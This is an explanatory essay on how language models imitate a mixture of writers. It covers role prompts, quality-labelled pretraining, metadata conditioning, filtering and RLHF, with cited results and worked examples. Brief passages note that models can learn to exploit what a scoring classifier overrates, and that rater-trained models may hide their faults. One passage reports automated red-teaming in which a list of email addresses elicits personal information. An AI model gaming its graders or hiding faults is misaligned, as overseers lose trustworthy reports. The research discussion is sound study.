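| Careless student | 51.6% | 68.7% |
| "Math rookie" | 45.3% | 72.9% |

The farmer role raised scores by 6.3 points on AQuA and 6.9 on SVAMP, compared with 10.3 and 8.5 for the teacher role. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on mathematical expertise. The remainder may, since the teacher role scored highest and the two weak-student roles fell below the baseline on both tests. But Kong and colleagues had also worked on the wording of the teacher prompt. A plain one-line version scored 57.1% on AQuA, and adding a cheerful sentence about the wonders of mathematics to the model's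 reply raised the score from 61.4% to 63.8%, an increase more than half as large as the gap between the farmer and teacher roles.

Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, combined expert roles with step-by-step instructions on 20 models and reported gains of up to 44 percentage points. The largest gain came from Gemma 3 12B on AQuA, which scored 23.2% with the step-by-step phrase alone, close to the 20% expected from guessing, and 67.3% with a role added. The role brought Gemma up to the level of three other models of 12 to 14 billion parameters, which scored between 59% and 70% without any role.

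Something other than ability probably held the score down. On another test, of elementary science, the same model answered 85.4% of questions correctly when asked directly and 32.8% when told to think step by step. An instruction to think can't have erased that much knowledge. The scoring software takes the first text that fits the expected format, such as a capital letter from A to E, so a change in layout could easily have looked like a loss of skill. For GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, the best role raised the AQuA score by 2.4 points compared with the question alone and lowered the school arithmetic score by about one point.

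Developers have trained many newer models to write long reasoning before they answer, so a role prompt adds less. Hu and colleagues tested two models fine-tuned on reasoning written by such a model. Every persona improved the models' scores for reasoning, coding and science, and an expert persona matched to the task did no better than a random one. Hu and colleagues think that any long prompt triggered the reasoning these models had learned.

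### Little room to improve an assistant

None of these experiments used a base model, and there seems to be no published test of expert roles on one. This matters because, after post-training, a model's default persona, which Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) calls the Assistant, already answers like a well-informed person.

Suppose post-training leaves 90% of the weight on experts who are right 95% of the time and 10% on amateurs who are right 70% of the time. The model is then right 92.5% of the time, and a perfect expert prompt could add only 2.5 points. The base model in the three-writer example started at 54.5%, so the same prompt could add 40.5 points. If the writer-mixture account is right, a role should therefore improve an assistant's accuracy very little. The same result would appear if role labels never affected skill, so the null results don't show which explanation is right.

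Post-training also teaches an assistant to follow "You are a lawyer" as an instruction, while a base model continues it as text. The closest test on a base model is in *TruthfulQA*, where Lin and colleagues gave GPT-3 a "helpful" prompt that mostly made it give less information. Chess networks respond strongly to signs of skill, but those signs are good and bad moves, not a player's description of himself.

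### Claiming expertise and showing it

A base model's response to a label depends on which writers use that label in its training text. Experts seldom begin an explanation by announcing that they are world-renowned, and such announcements are more common in advertisements, fiction and boasts on forums. Suppose experts write 30% of the text on some question but are a tenth as likely as other writers to introduce themselves this way. Putting the label in a prompt then lowers the experts' weight from 30% to about 4%. Technical wording would raise it, as in the three-writer example. These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones, but they illustrate how claiming expertise in a prompt could make the model less likely to imitate an expert. Stating the author's university post, as journals do, would probably work better, since experts' articles often include it.

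Labels also bring in associations unrelated to skill. Salewski and colleagues had two models describe types of birds and cars while playing different people, then tested how well an image classifier could recognise photographs from the descriptions. ChatGPT's descriptions of both birds and cars worked better when it posed as a white person than when it posed as a black person. When the roles were a car mechanic and an ornithologist, each did about twice as well as the other on its own subject. The same kind of prompt can therefore evoke both real specialist vocabulary and a racial bias.

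Telling a model that it is an expert can't supply knowledge it lacks. When prompted to act as an expert in high-school macroeconomics, Vicuna scored close to random guessing. Salewski and colleagues found that the advantage of expert roles became unclear on tasks where the model scored near chance, because it lacked the knowledge to solve the problems in any role. A prompt can bring out what a model has learned, and a user can add missing facts to the prompt, but calling the model an economist doesn't reliably do either.

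### Imitating weak students

Teachers might want a model to play a struggling pupil so they can practise explaining things or try out exam questions. An assistant's performance can drop much more than it can improve, so these prompts should have larger effects than expert roles.

In some tasks, the persona in a prompt changes how well a model performs. When Salewski and colleagues asked ChatGPT to describe car models as a two-year-old would, an image classifier identified about 4% of the cars from the descriptions. With a 20-year-old persona, it identified 54.9%. The two-year-old persona described different cars in similar words, which makes them hard to tell apart. Vicuna's behavior also changed with the persona's age in a game where a player repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown payoffs. As the persona's age rose to 20, the model explored less and earned more, which matches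 the general pattern in studies of children.

Anthropic traced a more recent example inside Claude Haiku 3.5. When told it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27, the model replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. With no role, or as a graduate student, it correctly answered 3√3. The researchers found internal features linking "preschool student" to young children, then to playing a child, and then to not knowing the answer. A feature for hard problems also contributed. It was inactive for the square root of 25, which the model answered even as a preschooler. The role kept the model from giving an answer it could otherwise give, but the imitation was inexact, since few preschoolers could answer either question. This was a preliminary look at one prompt.

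Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that models barely lowered their performance on ordinary tests when prompted to act as less educated people. They used six education levels, from "uneducated" to graduate. Scores rose by an average of 0.7 percentage points per level, or about 3.5 points over the whole range. Real people with such different education would differ far more on university-level questions. The scores of the largest Llama and Gemma models often followed roughly the order of the education levels, while the smaller ones and all the Qwen models mostly showed no significant pattern.

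A model imitating a pupil needs to make realistic mistakes as well as get a realistic score. A child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger will calculate 42 − 17 as 35, and will make the same kind of mistake on the next problem. A model that says it doesn't know, or makes random slips, might match the child's score without making any of the child's mistakes. Weakened chess engines had this fault, and the Maia networks avoided it by learning from the moves of weak players. Language models have likewise been trained on plenty of weak students' writing. Kang and colleagues found that base models stay closer to human writing than tuned ones, so a base model might imitate a pupil better.

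### Writing the prompt

Giving an assistant a role is a reasonable way to set the tone, format or level of detail, but it is unlikely to make the facts more accurate. Names and other decorative details are best left out. If the model doesn't write out its working on a problem with several steps, asking for the steps is likely to help more than telling it to answer as a professor.

Showing expertise in a prompt is also better than claiming it. One user might write, "You are a world-renowned statistician. Did my drug work?" Another might write, "In a randomised trial, 26 of 40 patients recovered on the drug and 17 of 40 on placebo. Give the difference in recovery rates with a 95% confidence interval, and say whether six dropouts in the drug group could change the conclusion." The second prompt resembles what people write when they know statistics, so on the imitation account it should get a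 more expert answer. None of the experiments above compared such a pair. The second prompt also contains the data and a precise question, which would help even if the imitation account were wrong.

With a base model, the user can also write the beginning of a document that an expert would finish, such as the results section of a trial report that stops just before the confidence interval. Similarly, a teacher who wants the model to imitate a pupil realistically can supply several of a real pupil's wrong answers, with the working. These give the model a particular mistake to continue, which the prompt "You are a weak student" does not.

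## Training text labelled or filtered by quality

A prompt can draw only on cues that the training text contains, and ordinary web text rarely includes a rating of its quality. In conditional training, developers add this information by scoring each piece of text before training and putting a label such as "good" or "bad" in front of it. When the model is in use, they put the "good" label before the point where its answer begins. The model still learns from the bad text, but under a different label.

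In the three-writer example, the model was right 54.5% of the time when the prompt gave no clue to its writer. Suppose a checker reviews every answer in the corpus and labels 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones as good. Then 84% of the answers labelled good are right, and an ideal model given the "good" label would also be right 84% of the time. With a perfect checker, this would rise to 100%, above the experts' 95%, because the answers labelled good would include every right answer, whoever wrote it, and no wrong ones. On questions that the corpus doesn't cover, the network would also have to learn what good answers have in common, which is harder.

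### Five ways to use a score

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared conditional training with four other ways of using scores during pretraining. All five need a reward function, R, which scores each segment of a document (a sentence of prose or a line of code). Korbak and colleagues used existing software to score the segments, but a reward model trained on people's ratings could also do this.

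| Method | How it uses the score |
|---|---|
| Conditional training | Puts a "good" token before each segment that reaches a threshold and a "bad" token before the rest |
| Filtering | Drops documents whose average score is below a threshold and repeats the others to fill the training budget |
| Unlikelihood | Trains normally on segments above a threshold and lowers the probability of every token in the rest |
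| Reward-weighted regression | Multiplies each segment's log-probability by exp(R/β), so that high-scoring segments count for more |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Does the same with exp(A/β), where A is the score minus the model's own running estimate of it |

The researchers tried to reduce three kinds of unwanted text. For offensive language, R was minus the probability that each sentence was toxic, as estimated by the classifier Detoxify. For personal information, R was minus the number of names, email addresses, phone numbers and similar details per character. For code, R was minus the number of violations of PEP 8, the Python style guide, per character. None of these scores measures whether the writer was right, so the experiments are better evidence about how labels work than about expertise.

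The researchers trained every model from scratch, with 124 million parameters, on 3.32 billion tokens of either Python code or web text, books and other writing. When sampling from models trained with conditional training, they started each sample with the "good" token and set the probability of the "bad" token to zero. They found that labelling each segment worked much better than labelling whole documents.

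### Cleaner text and its cost

To compare the methods, Korbak and colleagues drew 4,096 samples from each model at a temperature of 0.7. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, about 13 times lower. The score with conditional training was still falling when the training text ran out. Conditional training also had the best scores on personal information, while filtering did best on code style. Unlikelihood training greatly reduced toxicity but did little on the other two tasks. However, the same software labelled the training text and scored the samples, so a model could have improved its scores partly by learning what the software fails to detect.

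The two weighted methods barely improved on ordinary pretraining, perhaps partly because of their settings. In the toxicity experiment, β was 1 and R ranged from −1 to 0, so reward-weighted regression still trained the model to imitate the most offensive sentence, with exp(−1), or 37%, of the weight given to a harmless one.

The next table shows how the models did on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, after further training on each task.

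| Pretraining method | Toxicity models | Personal-information models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

Conditional training barely reduced performance here, and it slightly beat ordinary pretraining at predicting the last word of a passage. On the coding benchmark HumanEval, however, the models trained with feedback solved fewer problems than the ordinary one. Only filtering closed the gap on pass@100, the share of problems for which at least one of 100 samples works. But on personal information and code style, filtering moved the model's predictions further than any other method did from those of a much stronger model.

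Developers usually pretrain on everything and correct the model afterwards, so Korbak and colleagues also tested that order. They stopped ordinary pretraining after 50% or 90% of the tokens and used feedback only on the rest. The score for personal information, where lower is better, was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with feedback for the last half and 0.0023 with feedback for the last tenth. Even a tenth is more than the fine-tuning runs they cite for comparison, which used 0.1–1.6% of the training budget. They conclude that it is better for a model never to learn unwanted behaviour than to learn it and then unlearn it.

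The comparison is somewhat unfair to late labels, because adding the two new tokens to a trained model made it worse for the first 100 million tokens, a third of the shorter run. Korbak and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning at this stage but left it out because their results weren't competitive with supervised fine-tuning. The experiment therefore can't show whether labels in pretraining work better than well-executed reinforcement learning.

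Labelled models can still produce bad text. In another test, a language model wrote prompts designed to provoke such text, building on the most successful ones over ten rounds. For toxicity and personal information, the average score across all prompts was up to ten times lower with conditional training than without it. The worst single prompt for toxicity scored 0.96 against the ordinary model and 0.16 against the labelled one. For personal information, however, the labelled model did worse, at 0.058 compared with 0.036 for the ordinary model. Its worst prompt was a list of five email addresses, which makes a sixth address likely whatever label comes first.

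### Web addresses as labels

Scoring a whole corpus costs money, but most web text already comes with a web address, which can serve as a label. CTRL, built by Keskar and colleagues in 2019, was an early large model trained with labels of this kind. Its "control codes" named the source of each document, such as a website or a section of Reddit, and users could pick a code to control the kind of text the model generated.

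Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, used web addresses to improve a model's general performance. For the first 90% of training, they put the site's domain name before each document, without training the model to predict the name. They left the name out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% over ten tests, compared with 55.7% for ordinary pretraining. Ordinary pretraining needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, so the addresses cut the data needed by a third. A model trained without the final stage, which saw an address on every document, averaged only 50.3% when tested without addresses.

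Gao and colleagues then added to the prompt a web address that suggested a good source. They invented one to suit each test, such as the address of a quiz site for a science quiz. This raised the labelled model's average over all ten tests by only half a point, to 57.2%, and left the ordinary model almost unchanged, at 55.8%. Real addresses had larger effects when the prompt contained no worked examples. On a test of common sense, the labelled model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with that of the trivia site Fact Monster and 53.6% with that of the message board 4chan. Prompting with a label used in training can therefore improve a model's scores, which a line about being an expert mostly failed to do.

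Replacing each domain name with a random string during training gave the same 56.7%, so the addresses helped by showing which documents belonged together, not through their meaning. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to give more weight to useful sources, or may store the corpus in a more orderly way. The addresses do need to be meaningful if a user wants to prompt the model with an invented name that suggests a trustworthy site.

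### When labels help and when they don't

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, couldn't reproduce the gain from Gao's two-stage method, possibly because they used different data and testing software. They found a similar gain by mixing text labelled with full URLs and unlabelled text throughout training. Their model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 60 billion tokens, matched ordinary pretraining on 100 billion, but only when the prompt contained five worked examples. Without examples, the final scores were practically the same, at 46.9% and 46.7%.

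Quality scores did not help in the same experiment. The model trained with them averaged 46.6% with five examples, and asking it for text with the highest score raised this only to 47.0%. A follow-up paper, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), traced the failure to coarse labels. The corpus contained only text that had scored at least 3 out of 5, so rounding to whole numbers left three levels. With one more digit kept, the scores reduced the amount of training text needed by as much as the addresses did. Since a filter had already removed the worst text, these results are weak evidence of how well a coarse label would separate good pages from bad ones on the unfiltered web.

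In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for the role of the worked examples. They generated strings of symbols from 32 artificial grammars, each defined by five choices between two sets of rules. Labels in front of a string revealed none, some or all of the choices, and half of the training strings had their labels hidden. They then gave each trained model the start of an unlabelled string and counted how often it finished the string grammatically.

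| Choices revealed by the labels | 5-symbol prompt | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| All five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

With a short prompt, the labelled models failed almost completely. Probes of their internal states showed that they could not identify the grammar from a few symbols, while the unlabelled model could. When a label gives the writer's type, training does less to teach the network P(t | context), the estimate of who is writing. A longer prompt provides enough evidence to identify the type, and the network can then benefit from having learned each type more cleanly. This would explain why addresses helped Fan's model only when the prompt contained examples. The size of the drop would probably be different for real web text, which is far messier than text from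 32 grammars.

### Junk text and stored facts

Labels can also affect how many facts a model retains. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies mixed with junk and measured how much useful knowledge each model stored relative to its size. When seven-eighths of the tokens were junk that looked like random facts, the models stored much less unless they trained for much longer, because the junk took up capacity that could have held useful facts.

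Allen-Zhu and Li then put one special token before every useful biography, much as a web address marks a page from an encyclopedia. They marked the useful biographies because marking the junk would have helped less. The model stored as much after 300 exposures to each useful fact as a model trained without junk did after 100. They conclude that a model can detect which sources are rich in knowledge and learn from them first.

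The repair requires much more training text, though. When junk makes up seven-eighths of the text, 300 exposures to the useful part require 24 times as much text as 100 exposures without junk. If developers know which text is worthless, removing it takes far less computation than labelling it and training on it. But most bad web pages have some value, since even a page full of mistakes contains ordinary grammar and some true statements.

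### Filtering as a choice of demonstrators

Filtering removes weak demonstrators' text before training. For FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection of web pages, a version of Llama 3 rated more than 400,000 samples from 0 to 5 for educational value. The developers trained a simple regression model to predict these ratings, applied it to the rest of the pages and kept those that scored at least 3. Another collection, DCLM, consists of pages selected from the larger RefinedWeb collection using fastText, a small and fast text classifier.

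Gao and colleagues trained the same kind of model on DCLM and on RefinedWeb, and the DCLM model scored higher on average. When they filtered a pool of DCLM text further, using the same classifier to keep the best 70%, the average rose much less, from 55.7% to 56.0%. The score rose 1.1 points on exam questions (MMLU) and fell 1.9 on a test of common sense. These are single training runs, so either change could be noise, but both fit the idea that a filter for textbook-like pages discards some everyday knowledge.

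In the three-writer example, suppose a filter keeps 90% of the experts' text, 60% of the amateurs' and 20% of the novices'. The experts' share rises from 10% to 23% and the model's accuracy from 54.5% to 67%, but the filter removes 61% of the text. If developers instead kept all the text and labelled the pages that pass the filter as "good", an ideal model given that label would also be right 67% of the time. For a perfect predictor with unlimited text, the two methods are equivalent, because both produce the next-token probabilities among pages that pass. They differ in practice only because real corpora and networks are limited.

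The main argument for keeping bad text is that a model can learn much from it that is unrelated to its faults. Korbak and colleagues point out that good text is scarce, and cite earlier evidence that strict filtering harms a model's abilities, makes it less robust and can worsen social biases, for example when a toxicity filter removes text by or about minorities. A model that has never seen a common bug or a popular misconception may also be worse at recognising one in a user's question. And a classifier that rewards textbook prose may reject a terse forum post by the only person who knows how to repair a certain pump, which could leave the model with only incorrect posts about the pump to imitate.

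However, a model can still produce what it learned under a bad label. In the test with provoking prompts, a list of email addresses made it do so despite the "good" label, and a user who wanted such text could write similar prompts. Filtering also needs no label when the model is used, and it can reduce the capacity used on junk. The right choice depends on what is wrong with the text. Dropping spam and random strings is sensible because a model learns so little from them, and dropping instructions for making weapons is sensible if the aim is to stop anyone from recovering them. Labels are more attractive for clumsy or partly mistaken writing, because the useful part is harder to replace.

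A classifier that judges each page separately also doesn't measure how consistent the writers are with one another. Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, found in several sets of human demonstrations for robots that less consistent actions in the same situation often went with worse performance. Robot data is scarce, so a learner may see too few attempts for differences between people to average out as they do in millions of chess games.

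### Quality labels in newer models

Korbak's models were tiny, and their labels concerned manners and tidiness. *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to ability. A language model with 30 billion parameters rated documents for writing style, expertise, educational value, accuracy and efficiency, then gave each an overall label from "low" to "high". The researchers trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters from scratch on the labelled text and asked it for high-quality output at test time. It averaged 48.7% over several tests, compared with 43.1% for a model trained on the same text without labels. It scored 50.2% on school arithmetic problems, compared with 35.8% for the model without labels, and 58.4% on a set of short programming tasks, compared with 50.2%.

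Cui and colleagues found that, in further training on mathematics and code, models trained with quality labels reached the same scores as ordinary ones with up to 2.8 times less computation, including the computation used to rate the documents. Without a label at test time, these models did about as well as ordinary ones, so the gain came from prompting them with a high-quality label. Gao's models, by contrast, improved even without a web address in the prompt. Critiques of one or two sentences worked better than one-word labels, by 2.6 points on average. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for robot control in *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, where descriptions of what went wrong worked better than a single score.

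Labelling five levels of quality helped Cui's models, while labelling three did not help Fan's. Cui's text varied more in quality, and its ratings covered expertise and accuracy as well as educational value. But in the run from scratch, only the mathematics and code documents had labels, so the labels also indicated a document's subject, which may explain some of the improvement on those subjects. Training on the same documents with random quality labels would measure how much.

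In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) address the problem of context overruling a label. They start from a mixture of two types of writer, Wikipedia and Reddit. If the model has to infer the source, a few sentences that sound like Reddit can put it into what they call a "Reddit mode". A label in the text helps, but the network processes it with the rest of the text and may give it too little weight. Their model, Mancelle-3B, instead receives descriptions of the coming text through a separate network that the text can't change. During training, they also spliced together pieces of different documents, which makes the earlier text a poor guide to what comes next and forces the model to rely on the descriptions.

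Castillo and colleagues report that this model was easier to steer than comparable open models and resisted prompts designed to undo the steering. The descriptions cover what a passage is about and how it reads, but not whether it is correct. Applying the method to skill would require a description that reliably marks correct work, which is as hard to find as a reliable label.

### High scores that came from luck

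Asking a model for a high score can go wrong when scores depend partly on chance, because the highest ones may reflect luck instead of skill. This flaw is well known from reinforcement learning. Decision Transformer, a method Chen and colleagues published in 2021, trains a model on records of rewards, situations and actions, then asks it for an action that goes with a high reward. Korbak and colleagues compare their "good" token to this method.

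Suppose that 70% of demonstrators choose a safe action that always earns 60 points. The other 30% choose a gamble that earns 100 points one time in five and otherwise nothing, which is 20 points on average. A model that simply imitates them earns 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 20 = 48 points. If a user asks for 100 points, the model always gambles, because nobody who played safe ever scored 100, and it earns 20. Asking for the best result has made it worse than plain imitation. The reason is Bayes' rule:

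P(action | score) = P(action) × P(score | action) / P(score).

The rule favours actions that often produced the requested score, regardless of their average score. If the user asks for 60 points instead, the model chooses the safe action and earns 60.

A less demanding label also avoids most of the damage. If "good" means at least 50 points, every safe choice gets the label but only a fifth of the gambles do. The model given this label makes the safe choice 92% of the time and averages about 57 points. When the label records only success or failure, and the user cares only about success, an ideal model can't do worse with the label than without it. If an action succeeds with probability p, the label multiplies its weight by p, so the average success rate changes from E[p] to E[p²]/E[p], which is never smaller.

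Luck has little effect on the labels for much of the text in these studies. A style checker always gives the same line of code in the same file the same score, and a toxicity classifier rates the words on the page. Any mistakes such software makes are systematic, so the model learns to write what the software overrates.

Luck matters when the label depends on something the writer couldn't know. If developers labelled share tips by how much money they made, the best labels would go to wild bets that happened to pay off. A model asked for the best tips would then recommend wild bets. Health advice has the same problem if the label records whether the writer recovered, since many people recover whatever they do. Labelling each kind of advice by its average result over many cases would remove most of the luck. In the example with two actions, the labels would then be 60 and 20, and asking for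 the higher one would be safe.

Exam answers are a milder case. Suppose 70% of the solutions to multiple-choice problems come from people who reason properly and are right 80% of the time, and 30% come from people who guess among four options. If a checker labels solutions with right answers as good, 12% of the good solutions are still guesses. A model that imitates the good solutions will therefore guess on about 12% of new problems. It will be right on 73.5% of them, up from 63.5% without labels. Checking the working as well as the final answer would catch more of the guesses.

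## Fine-tuning on hired people's demonstrations and ratings

Besides labeling existing text by quality, developers can pay people to write the kind of answers they want or to judge the model's own answers. OpenAI tested both methods in two early projects, one on summarizing text and one on following general instructions.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. People who write a long post often add their own short summary, headed "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). The researchers collected 123,169 posts with such summaries, about two-thirds of them on relationships.

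They first fine-tuned pretrained models to predict the posters' summaries, which is the same kind of imitation as pretraining but with a narrower set of writers. Next, hired labellers read posts with two summaries each and chose the better one, producing 64,832 comparisons. The researchers used these to train a reward model, a copy of the fine-tuned network that outputs a single number, r, for a post and a summary. Its loss on each comparison is

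−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

If one summary scores 1 point higher than another, the reward model predicts that labellers will prefer it 73% of the time. With a 2-point lead, the predicted rate is 88%.

In the last step, the model wrote new summaries, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made the high-scoring ones more likely. The full reward included a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

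R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

Here x is the post and y is the summary. The model in training assigns probability π to the summary, and the model trained only to imitate the posters assigns it probability π₀. The strength of the penalty, β, was 0.05 in the main runs.

The labellers came from the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, and were paid by the hour. The researchers trained them on comparisons the researchers had already judged, and dismissed the weakest labellers. Labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of one set of comparisons, and researchers agreed with each other on 73%. Of the 21 labellers who answered a survey, 45% were American, 30% were Filipino, and about 85% had a university degree.

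Labellers preferred summaries by a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on ratings to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. They preferred those by an imitation model ten times its size only 43% of the time. For a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on ratings, the figure was about 70%, or 65% after adjusting for its summaries' greater length. On a seven-point scale, labellers gave the top mark to 23% of the posters' summaries, 20% of those by the 6.7-billion-parameter imitation model and 45% of those by the model trained on ratings. Imitation therefore produced summaries about as good as the ones it copied. All the models used greedy decoding, which removes scattered errors but not a habit that many posters share, such as leaving out half the story. Training on ratings improved coverage of the post more than any other quality.

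Cunningham points out that the labellers judged by explicit criteria that the posters had never seen, so the comparison with people isn't an equal one. The comparison with imitation isn't quite fair either. The ratings took thousands of hours, and Stiennon and colleagues say that paying labellers to spend a similar amount of time writing good summaries would have been too expensive. So the experiment shows that training on ratings produces better summaries than imitating Reddit users, but not that rating summaries is a better use of a labeller's time than writing demonstrations.

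### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same steps to GPT-3 and a wide range of requests, from stories to questions about code. About 40 contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts for the first step. For the reward model, they ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, which gives 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. Reinforcement learning used another 31,000 prompts from customers, without human-written answers.

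Ouyang and colleagues chose contractors for their skill at spotting sensitive content and their agreement with the researchers' rankings, not for knowledge of any subject. Of the 19 who answered a survey, three-quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each) and American (17%). The contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons.

The next table shows how often labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to other versions of the same size.

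| Compared with | InstructGPT preferred |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, the base model | 85% |
| GPT-3 with examples in the prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on demonstrations only | 73% |

Even an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters beat the 175-billion-parameter base model. The last two rows are close enough that a good prompt may have done nearly as well as 13,000 demonstrations, although Ouyang and colleagues rank the demonstrations higher overall. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for that prompt. The small gap fits the idea that demonstrations work largely as permanent conditioning, making the model write as a helpful assistant without a prompt to do so.

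The model trained only on demonstrations was not an especially strong baseline. Contractors wrote most of the prompts as well as the answers, and their answers to those prompts averaged only 38 tokens. The model trained on ratings also benefited from much more human work. But more imitation alone would probably not have closed the gap, because the answers people liked best did not come from the model that best predicted the demonstrations. After one pass through the demonstrations, the model started to get worse at predicting new ones, yet people liked its answers better after further passes, up to 16.

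### Writing a good answer and recognising one

Fine-tuning on demonstrations is still behavioural cloning, but the model now imitates hired writers instead of the web's writers. Cunningham thinks that because the hired writers are not experts, a model that predicts them may draw less on the specialised knowledge it could have taken from the web.

Ratings change the training target from what people write to what they approve of. If a model has learned to write summaries as good as the posters', and each has a 23% chance of earning the top mark, then there is a 65% chance that at least one of four independent summaries would earn it. Ratings can draw on tacit knowledge because a labeller can recognise and reward such a summary without being able to write one.

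Imitation also works poorly when the demonstrator is more able than the learner. A mathematician hired to write solutions may skip steps that seem obvious, and a model that copies this style will make mistakes in the steps it skips. The model would do better to write out every step, but it has no such solutions to copy. Stiennon and colleagues note that the loss function also doesn't distinguish important errors, such as inventing a fact, from unimportant ones, such as choosing a different synonym. Ratings apply to what the model wrote, so they can reward solutions that include every step and penalize invented facts.

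Ratings can be wrong because the rater may not know how the model produced an answer. A model can invent a quotation from a 600-page book in a moment, but a rater may have to search the whole book to be sure the quotation is false. Even a rater with more general knowledge than the model can miss it. Requiring the model to give page numbers or explain how it reached its answer helps, but training on raters' approval can discourage explanations that expose a fault.

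A person who can both do the task and judge it can therefore contribute more than someone with only one of those skills. Raters can only reward answers that the model produces. If it solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, they would have to read about 10,000 answers to find one success. A few demonstrations could make successes common enough for raters to find and reward. A person with both skills can also adapt a demonstration to the model's abilities by including steps an expert would normally leave out. When rating, they are more likely to notice a plausible mistake.

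### How ratings reweight the starting model

The penalty for leaving the starting model determines what reinforcement learning would produce if it worked perfectly. For a given prompt, the aim is to find the probabilities π that maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y))],

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. The best choice is

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve this equation for r(y) and substitute the result into J. This gives

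J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so J is highest there. The best policy is therefore the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled.

The base model in the three-writer example was right 54.5% of the time. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.5. Each right answer's probability is multiplied by e², or about 7.39. The share of right answers becomes 0.545 × 7.39 / (0.545 × 7.39 + 0.455), or about 90%.

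Since the starting model is a mixture of writers, the formula also gives each type of writer a new weight and a new accuracy.

| Writer type | Weight before | Weight after | Right answers before | Right answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 10% | 15.8% | 95% | 99.3% |
| Amateur | 30% | 36.6% | 70% | 94.5% |
| Novice | 60% | 47.6% | 40% | 83.1% |

Most of the gain comes from choosing right answers, whoever gives them, and much less from choosing better writers. This matters for questions nobody has rated, because there is no reward to identify the right answers. If only the shift toward better writers carried over, accuracy on new questions would rise from 54.5% to about 60%. If the network learned over thousands of questions that expert writing earns more reward, its accuracy could rise further, up to the experts' 95%.

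Ratings can correct a misconception that many writers share, which a low temperature can't do. In the earlier example, 45% of writers held the misconception and 40% gave the right answer, so greedy decoding was always wrong. If raters reward the right answer and β is 0.5, its share rises from 40% to 83%. But if the raters hold the misconception and reward it, the misconception's share rises from 45% to 86% and the right answer's falls to 10%.

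With a moderate penalty, ratings mostly reweight what the model has learned from imitation. An answer that the starting model gives once in a million attempts is still very rare after its probability rises sevenfold. Stiennon and colleagues used a far weaker penalty of 0.05. At that setting, a one-point lead multiplies a summary's odds relative to another by e²⁰, or about 485 million, although labellers would prefer it only 73% of the time.

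Their models moved a long way from the starting model, though not as far as the formula allows. The divergence was 18 for the smaller model and 14 for the larger one. Choosing the best of N samples from the starting model gives a divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N, so reaching 14 would take about 3 million samples. The formula still describes a reweighting, but it may favour summaries that the starting model would almost never have written.

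### Imitating a stronger model

Hired people are slow and expensive, so many developers have used answers from a stronger model as demonstrations. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested how much a weaker model gains from training on such answers. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted online.

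About 70 crowdworkers compared answers from models fine-tuned to imitate ChatGPT with ChatGPT's own answers to 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, exam questions and programming, the imitation models did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. Training on more conversations didn't help, but starting from a larger base model did.

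In one example, the imitation model and ChatGPT each answered a question about the difference between two reinforcement-learning algorithms. The imitation model's answer had the same layout as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, and the same confident tone, but its content was completely wrong. Crowdworkers without training in the subject could easily miss the errors. Gudibande and colleagues had left programming questions out of the human comparison because crowdworkers couldn't judge them reliably.

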